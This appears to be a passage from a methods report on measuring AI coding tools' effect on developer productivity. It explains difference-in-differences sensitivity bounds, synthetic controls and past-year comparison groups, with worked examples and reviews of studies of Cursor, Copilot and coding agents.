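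A flat pre-trend is no evidence against another change that begins in the month of adoption. Ana's output was flat until March, so her event-study plot would show no sign of a problem.

The usual test can also miss a real trend. If adopters' output was already growing 1% a month faster than the comparison group's, the event-study coefficient six months before adoption would be about −0.05. With a standard error of 0.05, a test on that coefficient would detect the difference only about one time in six. A year after adoption, the same difference in growth would have added about 13 percentage points to the estimated effect.

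Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, warn that relying on tests for pre-existing trends also causes statistical problems. If researchers proceed only when the test finds no trend, they keep the samples in which noise happened to hide one.

### Bounds on the error

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range. They treat each event-study coefficient as the sum of AI's effect and the difference in trends:

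estimate = effect + difference in trends

The effect is zero before adoption, so the estimates for those months reflect only the difference in trends, plus noise. The analyst assumes that after adoption this difference changes from one month to the next by at most M times its largest monthly change before adoption.

Suppose the coefficients are −0.01 three months before adoption, +0.03 two months before and 0 in the month before, which is the reference. The monthly changes are +0.04 and −0.03, so the largest is 0.04. After adoption, the estimate is 0.20 in each of three months. With M = 1, the gap between the trends can reach 0.04 in the first month, 0.08 in the second and 0.12 in the third.

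| Month of use | Estimate | Largest error with M = 1 | Range for uplift | M at which the range reaches no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.17 to 1.27 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.13 to 1.32 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.08 to 1.38 | 1.7 |

The full method widens these ranges to allow for noise in the estimates. The last column shows how much larger the difference in trends would have to be before the result disappeared.

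Rambachan and Roth also give a bound for differences that build up smoothly. Suppose adopters had been pulling ahead by a steady 0.02 a month. Extending that trend to the third month of use accounts for 0.06 of the estimate and leaves an effect of 0.14. If the trend's slope can change by up to 0.01 each month, the effect lies between 0.08 and 0.20.

moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to software for the method, calls M = 1 a natural benchmark. I think that is too generous when developers choose their own dates. A new project that raises output by 30% in one month adds 0.26 to the logarithm, and the example would need an M of about 6.6 to allow for it. An analyst could set M from the same logs, by measuring how much output jumps when developers start a project without adopting anything.

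### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that added a configuration file for the Cursor code editor between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but had grown in similar ways over the previous six months. Its main estimates use the imputation method on monthly data up to August 2025.

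Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and lines of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month. After two months, neither gain was statistically detectable. Code complexity rose by an average of 42%, warnings from an automated checker also rose, and both stayed high.

The team repeated the analysis with the other estimators, which gave quite different averages:

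| Outcome | Two-way fixed effects | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +18%* | +3% | −1% |
| Lines added | +83%* | +29%* | +54%* |
| Checker warnings | +18%* | +30%* | −10% |
| Code complexity | +26%* | +42%* | −4% |

An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level. Only the two-way regression shows a clear average gain in commits, and its estimate is probably too high because the effect fades over time. The regression compares new adopters with projects that had adopted earlier, and those projects were slowing down after an initial burst, which made the new adopters' gain look larger.

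The estimated 42% rise in complexity is less secure than it appears, since Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives −4%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Noise alone can't easily explain a gap that large. He et al. point to small cohorts, many with under 100 projects, and to differences in how the methods adjust for other variables. The imputation and two-way estimates adjust for the codebase's current size and number of contributors, which Cursor itself may have changed.

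The paper considers two explanations for the short-lived speed-up. One is that complicated code slows later work, but by the paper's estimate, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. The other is that developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing the configuration file, which fits this explanation.

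It also fits the busy-project explanation, because people edit configuration files when they are working hard on a project. The effect was weaker but still present when the team kept only months with at least ten commits. Projects going dormant are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a burst of work that began when a project adopted Cursor could still explain part of it.

### Agents as a first or second AI tool

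*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, from some of the same researchers, dates a project's adoption to its first pull request from an agent and uses the imputation method. It matches 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI code editor to 606 controls, and 117 projects that had such an editor to 73 controls.

Commits rose by 36% in projects without an earlier tool (interval roughly +23% to +51%) and by 3% in projects with one (interval −14% to +23%). The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

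| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, month of adoption | +111% | +16% to +28% over the first three months |
| Commits, average | +36% | +3% |
| Commits, six months later | still above the prediction | about −35% |

A second AI tool may add little to the first, but other differences between the projects could also explain the result. Projects with an AI editor had a median of 740 pull requests, compared with 122 for the others, and larger projects may be slower to review and merge an agent's work. Some of the "first tool" projects may also have used AI before, because the editor was counted only if someone committed its configuration file.

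The selection of projects probably inflates the 36%. Adopters needed at least ten pull requests from agents, most or all of which came after the adoption date. This rule excluded projects that tried an agent once and then became inactive, while control projects that became inactive were kept. Dating adoption by a visible trace also tends to place it in busy months, as with the OpenHands projects. Neither problem explains the gap between the two groups, since the same rules applied to both.

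The study found that complexity rose in both groups, but in projects with an earlier editor, it was already significantly higher two months before they adopted the agent. The researchers found no sustained trend before adoption, though they acknowledged that such isolated differences are concerning.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divides the same adopters by whether they had committed written instructions for AI, and associates the instructions with a smaller decline in code quality. The 273 projects with instructions were also more popular and more active than the 236 without, so good engineering habits may explain both the instructions and the smaller decline.

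### The company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which he co-wrote, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a ratio of 2.09.

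Other company-wide changes may have coincided with the mandate, and most developers did not start using AI on that date. Some had already used Cursor for months, while others took up Claude Code weeks or months later. A plot centred on the mandate would average their separate jumps into a gradual rise, so the team used tool records to centre the analysis on each developer's own adoption date.

The main analysis covers 451 adopters and 113 developers with no recorded AI use. Early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before they adopted AI, so comparing output levels would not have shown AI's effect.

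| Method | Coefficient | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developer effects and one shift for all months after the mandate | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Developer effects and a separate effect for each month | 0.201 | 1.22 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.162, not significant | 1.18 |
| Imputation | 0.132, p < 0.10 | 1.14 |

The estimate falls from 1.42 to 1.22 when the model includes a separate effect for each month, because everyone's output climbed in early 2026. It falls again when the controls are limited to people who have not yet adopted AI. By early 2026 there were few of them, and their output was rising too. He et al. think the lower figures understate AI's effect, which they believe grows with use. They may be right, especially if the remaining controls were benefiting from AI in other ways.

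The higher figures are also questionable because the regressions count a month without recorded AI use as a month without AI, even for someone who adopted long before. People who do little coding in a month are less likely to open an AI tool, so the regressions will tend to count quiet months as months without AI.

The event study's coefficients before adoption range from −0.01 to +0.12. None differs significantly from zero, but +0.12 is almost as large as the whole effect that the imputation method estimates, so the test could easily have missed a difference that matters. The imputation method's own estimates before adoption are smaller, between −0.02 and +0.06.

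The paper's preferred estimate is 1.46, which combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a further gain as a developer accumulates AI-written code. The paper calls the further gain an association, because productive developers accumulate more code of every kind. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but the paper grouped users by how much they used AI after adopting it. Before adoption, the heavy users' figures fluctuated between −0.7 and +0.6, so this group was hard to predict even without AI.

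Extra working days account for up to a third of the jump at adoption. AI may have encouraged people to work more, or they may have adopted it when their projects were busy. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the gain probably didn't come from deliberately splitting work into smaller pull requests. I would put the effect of adoption at this company at a factor of between 1.1 and 1.25. Any higher estimate depends on how much of the link between use and output is causal.

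### Comparing one engineer's weeks

Once everyone has adopted AI, an analyst can still compare the same person's weeks of heavy and light use. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot (suggestions, prompts and acceptances) and divided the weeks with any use into three equal groups of low, moderate and heavy use. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in low-use weeks than in their own weeks without Copilot, 39% more in moderate weeks and 41% more in heavy ones.

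Engineers did not use Copilot at all in about a third of the weeks, so the 41% overstates the uplift from having it. Even if every percentage is causal, the average uplift over all weeks is roughly 23%.

Busy weeks are again the main threat. Heilman and colleagues controlled for the hours each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers each week, so they compared weeks of similar measured effort. If Copilot saves time, this control also removes that gain and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is causal only if nothing else raises both Copilot use and output in the same week, and no test can establish that.

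Three results count against other explanations for the gain. Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Teams and other office programs did not predict pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely cause. An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the cause. The gain was largest, at 70% in heavy weeks, for pull requests touching seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

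In another check, Heilman and colleagues found that engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use. They take this as evidence that people were not writing more by reviewing less. This seems to me less reassuring than they suggest, because an engineer having a focused, productive week would do more of both, with or without AI. Copilot also offers suggestions as people type, so an hour of fluent coding produces more interactions than an hour spent puzzling over a bug, and probably more finished work too. Heilman and colleagues accept that easier tasks and bursts of motivation remain possible explanations.

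### Adoption dates that somebody else set

The best way to handle self-chosen adoption dates is to find firms whose dates had another cause. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the contract review dates of 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Large firms tend to buy software when legal, security and finance staff meet to review an existing contract, and the schedule for GitHub reviews was set before Copilot for businesses launched in January 2023. A firm with an early review therefore had a reason to adopt early that was unrelated to its workload.

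A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The researchers compared hiring across firms with different review dates, then scaled up the difference because the review changed the adoption date of only some firms. They estimate that adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% among firms whose adoption date the review changed. The review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot launched, or on later hiring of staff such as accountants. Early adopters as a whole had been hiring more before the launch, so comparing them directly with later adopters could have made that growth look like an effect of AI.

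The study measures hiring, but the same calculation works for output. If teams with an early review produced 4% more than teams still waiting, and were 20 percentage points more likely to use the tool, the effect on teams that adopted the tool because of the review would be 0.04/0.20 = 20%. This assumes that the review affects output only through the tool, so the method would fail if the review also brought a faster testing system. Small differences in take-up also magnify noise, since dividing by 0.20 makes any error in the output difference five times as large. To use this method, an AI lab would need many teams and a timetable for budgets or security approvals fixed before anyone knew which model was coming.

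## Synthetic controls

Companies often try a new tool with one team before buying it for everyone. Difference-in-differences needs a comparison team, or group of teams, whose output would have moved in parallel with the adopter's without the tool, and there may not be one. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several teams without the tool, with weights chosen so that the average follows the adopter's output as closely as possible before adoption. After adoption, the same weighted average estimates the adopter's missing Y(0). The teams that can enter the average are called the donor pool.

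Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, in a study of how terrorism affected the economy of a Spanish region. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) applied it to the tobacco control programme that California began in 1988. The study compared California with a weighted average of other states and estimated that by 2000 annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower than they would have been without the programme.

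### Finding the weights

Let team 1 be the adopter and teams 2 to J + 1 the donors. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, a guide to when the method is feasible, describes the standard choice of weights, which minimizes

sum over h of v_h × (X_h1 − sum over j of w_j X_hj)²

with every w_j at least zero and all of them adding up to one. X_hj is the value of predictor h for team j, such as its output in a past month or the share of its work that is bug fixing. The constant v_h sets how much a mismatch on that predictor matters. In the simplest version, the predictors are output in each month before adoption and every v_h is 1. The estimated effect in a later month t is then Y_1t − (sum over j of w_j Y_jt), and dividing the first term by the second gives the uplift. Output has to be per engineer, because weights that add up to one cannot correct for differences in team size.

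Suppose a company gives a coding agent to its Search team in month 5, while three other teams continue to work without it. The table shows merged changes per engineer, with figures for months with the agent in bold.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14 | 18 | 17 | 19 | **23** | **25** |
| Maps | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Billing | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
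| Storage | 30 | 28 | 29 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Synthetic Search | 15 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 21 |

No single donor resembles Search. Using Maps alone, the squared errors over months 1 to 4 add up to 70, and using Billing alone also gives 70. With a weight of w on Maps and 1 − w on Billing, the total is

70 − 272w + 272w²

This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 2. Moving any weight to Storage raises it, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Synthetic Search is one change too high in month 1, one too low in month 2, and exactly right in months 3 and 4.

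In months 5 and 6, Search merges 23 and 25 changes, while its synthetic control merges 19 and 21, so the uplift is 48/40 = 1.2. Difference-in-differences with the plain average of the three donors would give 1.33, because it assumes that without the agent Search would have risen by only 1 change between the two periods, as that average did. But Search was already growing faster than the average donor before it had the agent.

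Without the rule against negative weights, the best fit would put about 0.35 on Maps, 0.83 on Billing and −0.17 on Storage. The negative weight means the estimate for Search goes up when Storage's output goes down, which is hard to justify. Ordinary regression allows such weights, so it can extrapolate beyond the range of the donors' output.

The rule also tends to give most donors zero weight. In Abadie's main example, the effect of reunification on West Germany's income per person, 5 of the 16 donor countries make up the whole synthetic control: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09). A reader who knows these countries can judge the comparison. If reunification drew trade and investment away from Austria, for instance, synthetic West Germany is too poor and the estimated loss is too small. An engineering manager could examine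 a list of two or three donor teams in the same way.

### Ranking the gap against placebos

An ordinary standard error can't be calculated from a single adopter. Abadie and colleagues instead repeat the analysis on each donor as if it had adopted the tool on the same date. If donors that didn't adopt the tool often show gaps as large as the adopter's, the adopter's gap is weak evidence of an effect.

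Some donors are hard to match even before the adoption date, and they will show large gaps afterwards for the same reason. The test therefore divides each team's root mean squared gap after the adoption date by its root mean squared gap before that date, and ranks teams by this ratio. The p-value is the share of all J + 1 teams, including the adopter, whose ratio is at least as large as the adopter's.

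| Team analysed as the adopter | Typical gap before | Typical gap after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Billing | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Maps | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Storage | 7.8 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Maps and Storage have larger gaps than Search after month 4, but they were just as badly matched beforehand. Billing comes close to Search because each placebo run draws on all the other teams, and synthetic Billing is 65% Search. When Search's output jumps, Billing therefore seems to fall behind. Counting only gains removes this problem, since both of Billing's gaps are losses. Abadie notes that such one-sided tests can detect effects much better in small samples.

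Search ranks first out of four, so the p-value is 1/4 = 0.25. With J donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1), so three donors could not have given a lower one however much the agent helped. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors, and with exactly 19 the adopter must rank first.

A second adopter lowers the smallest possible p-value. With seven teams and one adopter, it is 1/7 = 0.14. With two adopters among the seven, the analyst can compare the real pair with all 21 possible pairs, so the minimum falls to 1/21 = 0.048.

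These p-values have their usual meaning only if the company chose the adopter at random. Otherwise the ranking shows how unusual the adopter's output was, but not why. If Search asked for the agent because it was about to start a busy project, it could easily rank first even if the agent had no effect.

### When a good match misleads, or no match exists

A close match before adoption is convincing only if it would have been hard to achieve by luck. Suppose output without AI follows

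Y_jt(0) = c_t + μ_j f_t + e_jt

where c_t is the change that all teams share, f_t is something that affects teams unequally, such as a shortage of computing power, μ_j is how strongly it affects team j, and e_jt is noise. The synthetic control should have the same μ as the adopter. If the baseline covers two years and several shortages, donors that barely use the computing cluster will not track a team that depends on it. But if it covers four quiet months, they may track it perfectly well. The next shortage will then open a gap between the two, and the analyst will blame the tool.

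With few baseline months and many donors, the weights can also fit the noise. Abadie explains that when the match is good, the upper bound on the method's bias falls as the baseline gets longer and rises with the noise and the number of donors. A small company therefore faces a tradeoff, because adding donors lowers the smallest possible p-value but makes a lucky match more likely. Leaving out teams that do very different work and smoothing the noisiest series both help. The four-month baseline in the Search example would be far too short in practice.

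Analysts can check for overfitting by holding out part of the baseline. Abadie backdates German reunification to 1980 and computes the weights from earlier data. Synthetic West Germany still follows the real one through the 1980s, and the gap opens only around 1990. Similarly, a team with two years of baseline records can fit the weights on the first year and check whether they predict the second.

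A longer baseline cannot fix a bad match, and Abadie advises against using the method when the match is bad. The most common cause is an adopter outside the range of the donors. Suppose Storage had been the team with the agent. It merged more changes than every other team in all four early months, so no weighted average of those teams can match it, and the closest is Billing alone. Storage was already 5 to 10 changes above Billing in those months, so being 6 and 3 above in months 5 and 6 does not show a gain. AI adopters may often be in this position, like the highly productive early adopters at the company that set out to double its output.

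Matching growth rates, or each team's deviation from its own average, allows the levels to differ. But month-to-month changes are usually noisier than levels, which makes overfitting more likely. This approach also assumes that a team's level is unrelated to how fast it grows.

Donors can have shocks of their own. If an office move had cut Maps to 12 merged changes in each of months 5 and 6, instead of 18 and 20, synthetic Search would have fallen to 16 and 17, and the agent's estimated uplift would have risen from 1.2 to 1.45. Data from before adoption would not have revealed the problem. When Abadie and colleagues studied California, they left out states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or raised tobacco taxes substantially. For unrecorded shocks, the analyst can drop each weighted donor in turn and recompute the estimate. West Germany's estimated loss remained whichever country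 was dropped. The Search estimate would fail this test because no good match remains without Maps.

### Two extensions

The original method handles one adopter at a time. *Generalized Synthetic Control Method* (Xu, 2017) extends it to many adopters with different start dates by estimating the terms in the equation above directly. It first uses only the donors to estimate the factors f_t that move their output. It then uses each adopter's months before adoption to estimate how strongly each factor affects that adopter's output. Finally, it combines the two estimates to predict the adopter's later output without the tool.

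Xu's method corrects for one kind of failure of parallel trends, in which a shared shock affects teams by different amounts. Suppose each computing shortage reduces merged changes by 6 at Search and by 2 at the average comparison team. If a shortage follows adoption, difference-in-differences adjusts for a loss of 2 and attributes the other 4 to the agent. Xu's method uses earlier shortages to estimate that Search loses 6, and adjusts for the full loss. It chooses the number of factors by cross-validation, which means hiding some months before adoption and keeping the number of factors that predicts them best. If the model includes only a fixed level for each team and a shared change for each month, it makes the same parallel-trends assumption as difference-in-differences.

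Xu warns that the method needs a longer baseline than difference-in-differences and will produce an estimate even when the adopters look nothing like the donors. In that case, the original method fails visibly because the two lines on the plot do not meet. A factor model also cannot account for something that happens to only one team, such as Ana's busy project in March.

Synthetic difference-in-differences, from Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, keeps the weights on donors and adds weights on months. It chooses b, the tool's effect, to minimize

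sum over i and t of (Y_it − m − a_i − c_t − b D_it)² × w_i × l_t

Here m is a constant, a_i is team i's usual level, c_t is the change in month t, w_i is the weight on team i, and l_t is the weight on month t. With equal weights everywhere, the method is ordinary difference-in-differences. Removing a_i and the month weights turns it into a synthetic control.

The a_i terms allow for an adopter outside the donors' range, because the weighted donors only have to run parallel to it. If Search had merged 20 more changes every month, no weighted average of the three donors could have matched it. An equal mix of Maps and Billing would still have run parallel to Search before adoption, 20 changes lower, and subtracting the mix's before-to-after difference from Search's would again have given a gain of 4. A penalty on large weights also spreads the weight over more donors, so a shock to any one donor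 affects the estimate less.

The month weights favour the earlier months that best predict the donors' output after the adoption date. A team's output from two years ago, before a reorganisation, may be a poor predictor of its output now, so those months can get a weight of zero.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues ran all three methods on the California data to estimate the average change in packs per person per year over the 12 years from 1989.

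| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

The first estimate is twice the last, though both use the same data. The first is the least credible because California's trend clearly differed from the average state's before 1989. Arkhangelsky and colleagues prefer their own estimate to the synthetic control's, but the standard errors are too large to show which is more accurate. An AI lab that ran only one of these methods on a pilot team would not know how much its estimate depended on the choice of method.

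### Copilot in open-source projects

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) is the main application of synthetic controls to AI tools. It covers 7,637 active GitHub projects from January 2021 to December 2022 and uses GitHub's own records of the share of each project's contributors who used Copilot each month. At least one contributor used Copilot in 4,491 of the projects. No one used it in the other 3,146, where developers worked in code editors that did not support it.

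Merged pull requests rose by 5.9% after a project's first use of Copilot, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it, which the paper calls coordination time, rose by 8.0%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Comments per merged pull request rose by 6.5%. The number of pull requests merged within three days of submission still rose by 4.1%, so the delay did not cancel the gain.

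The paper uses Xu's method, but cross-validation chose zero factors, so each project's prediction was its own usual level plus the monthly change among projects without Copilot. No project got extra weight for resembling the adopter, and the result depends on parallel trends, as the imputation estimates for Cursor do. The method does avoid using earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones. Cross-validation can detect patterns that many projects share, but not a burst of work that begins in one project when it adopts Copilot. Song and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the choice of zero factors as a sign that the fixed levels and monthly changes had dealt with confounders that vary over time.

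The way adoption is dated could also inflate the estimate. A project counts as an adopter from the first month in which any contributor uses Copilot, and a month with more contributors is more likely to include a Copilot user. However, the paper's plots show output dipping at adoption, which would be unexpected if projects tended to adopt in their busiest months.

Other versions of the analysis give estimates of quite different sizes. The figures below are log changes multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes when small.

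| Analysis | Merged pull requests | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Only projects with a supported editor, matched by editor, to March 2022 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Two-way fixed effects, larger sample | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Including projects with two developers | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Using past collaborators' early adoption to predict a project's own | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Matched pairs, all adopters dated to June 2021 | 17.2 | 14.8 |

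Every estimate is positive, so Copilot probably raised contributions in these projects. The size of the increase is far less certain than a standard error of 0.7 suggests. The last row is especially puzzling because its estimate is almost three times the main one, even though it counts months before many projects had started using Copilot as months with it, which Song and colleagues expected to make the estimate too low.

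The 5.9% gain combines a 3.4% rise in the number of people with a merged pull request and a 2.1% rise in merged pull requests per person, so it does not measure the uplift for an individual developer. More than half of the gain came from more people contributing, which matters to an open-source project but has no equivalent in a company with a fixed staff. The 2.1% understates the effect on Copilot users because it averages over all contributors, including those who did not use Copilot.

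A small estimate is typical of this kind of study. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed research on AI and productivity and found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments. They also report evidence that AI shifts software developers' time from project management and coordination to coding. This is compatible with the longer merge times that Song and colleagues found, since developers can spend a smaller share of their time on coordination even if each pull request takes longer to merge.

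The size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest, because Copilot was an autocomplete tool in 2021 and 2022 and the data end before coding agents existed. The rise in discussion and merging time remains more relevant, because Chen and Stratton later found a similar strain on code review at firms using agents.

### What a company needs for a donor pool

A company planning a pilot should first count the teams that could serve as donors. With a single adopter and fewer than 19 donors, the p-value cannot be as low as 0.05. Individual developers make poor substitutes for teams because their monthly output is so erratic. Groups of developers, such as those Murphy-Hill and colleagues used as comparison series, have steadier output.

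As in a staggered rollout, the donors should face the same outside events as the pilot team but have separate code and reviewers. Few teams meet both conditions, because the teams most similar to the pilot team often work with it. Abadie suggests dropping the donors most exposed to spillovers and checking how much worse the match becomes. If it becomes much worse, the company can keep those donors and state the likely direction of the bias.

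Each team needs a long record of output, measured the same way throughout, and a log of reorganisations, staff losses and changes of project. The company should pick a pilot team whose output lies within the donors' range, usually a typical team rather than its strongest. The effect also needs to be fairly large to be detectable. If a team's output normally swings by 15% for reasons unrelated to AI, a 10% gain will not stand out from the placebos.

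The weights depend only on data from before adoption, so the company can calculate and publish them before the pilot begins. Nobody can then try different donors until the result looks right. Moving the start date back to allow for anticipation does no harm, because the method estimates a separate gap for each month, and the gap can be zero in the months before the tool arrives.

Donor teams must also go without the tool for the whole pilot, and they cannot have already adopted a similar one. In a company where nearly everyone uses AI, there may be no eligible donors.

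## Finding a comparison when almost every developer uses AI

Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls both need a comparison group of people who don't use AI, and such people are becoming scarce. They are also hard to identify. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that 76% of the people who used autonomous coding agents did so only in private projects. A researcher working from public records could have mistaken any of them for a non-user.

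### What a contaminated comparison group does to the estimate

AI use in the comparison group lowers the estimate, as in Denteh and Kédagni's formula for mislabelled adopters. If AI raises output by 40% and half of the comparison group starts using it during the study, the measured effect is only 20%. In general, if AI's effect is e, and the share of the comparison group that uses AI rises by c during the study,

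measured effect = e − c × e = (1 − c) × e

Dividing the estimate by 1 − c corrects the bias but magnifies the noise. With c = 0.9, the correction turns a measured effect of 4% into 40%, and an error of 3 percentage points into 30.

Only adoption during the study causes this bias. If both groups already used AI and the comparison group kept the same tools throughout, c is 0. The study then estimates what a newer tool adds to the old ones rather than the uplift over no AI, as METR's pilot with Fable 5 did.

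Model upgrades can distort the comparison even when the comparison group keeps the same tool. Suppose a provider upgrades the model behind that group's assistant, and the group's output rises from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would be without AI, a 25% increase. Over the same months, another group adopts an agent and goes from 1.2 to 1.8 times, a 50% increase. The estimated effect is then 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, which is correct for the agent relative to the upgraded assistant but too low for the agent relative to the original assistant.

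### Controls from the year before

Demirer and colleagues avoid comparing adopters with today's non-users by drawing their controls from a year earlier. For example, they compare a developer who first used OpenAI's Codex on 10 September 2025 with one who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. Among eligible developers, they choose the one whose commits over the previous 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's. They follow both people for 30 weeks and divide each person's output by their own average before the matching date. If the adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 12 and the control goes from 4 to 5, the estimated effect is 2.4 − 1.25 = 1.15, or +115%.

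The comparison group comes from the earlier year because hidden AI use would contaminate a group from the same year, and because the developers who still avoided AI in 2025 may have been less active for reasons unrelated to AI.

The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

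| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits increase by a total of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three tools. These totals add percentages from different groups of developers, so there may be no developer in the data whose commits rose by 180%.

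The figures for autonomous agents have no comparison group. An agent writes no commits before a developer adopts it, so all its later commits count as a gain, even those that replace the developer's own work. Any such replacement lowers the figure for interactive agents, which covers the commits the same developers wrote outside the autonomous agents' pull requests. The sum of the two figures is therefore more informative than the 34% alone.

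The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 1 commit to 3 and another from 20 to 30, the average gain is 125%, but their joint output rises by only 57%. The actual gains were also much larger for people who wrote little code beforehand. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. In a separate analysis of the change in the number of commits, the gain for the most active tenth was only 12%. Professional engineers at an AI lab probably resemble the most active group more than the average GitHub user, so the 109% is a poor guide to their joint output.

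### Why the gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. At each stage, people must review, combine and test what arrives from the stage before, and faster coding does not give them more time for this. In their model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor

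B = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A low σ means extra code is of little use without extra human work.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 at the first stage. Applying the formula stage by stage then gives rises of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). Even if AI could write unlimited code, the model would still predict a rise of only 9% in releases, because nearly all the possible benefit has already occurred.

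Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than this limit. They also raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help with later stages too, so the bottleneck may move as agents improve.

The bottleneck explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the strain on code review that Chen and Stratton found inside firms. But two parameters chosen to fit five numbers will often fit them well. The way the study counts releases could also produce some of the shrinkage. For each developer, it counts how many of the projects they worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release that week, no matter who published it. In a project with 50 contributors, one person's new agent will hardly change the release schedule, even if that person has no bottleneck. AI also tends to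 write longer code, which inflates the line counts at the start of the chain.

App stores provide a rough check beyond GitHub. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be low quality, or users may not have had time to find them.

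### What past controls assume about the year in between

A general rise in output between 2024 and 2025 does not bias these estimates, because each person's earlier weeks are their baseline. The estimates are biased if, even without the new tool, output would have changed differently within the 2025 window than it did within the 2024 window. Suppose the control goes from 10 commits to 11 in autumn 2024, and the adopter goes from 10 to 20 in autumn 2025. The estimated effect is 9 commits, or 90% of the baseline. But if better chatbots and AI-written tools from colleagues would have taken the adopter from 10 to 13 anyway, the agent's effect is 7 commits, or 70%.

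GitHub's totals suggest that the two years differed. The number of pull requests merged each month grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated in early 2025. Coding agents probably caused much of the acceleration, as Demirer and colleagues believe. But past controls cannot separate the effect of the agent a developer adopted from the effects of other AI improvements that reached developers in the same year.

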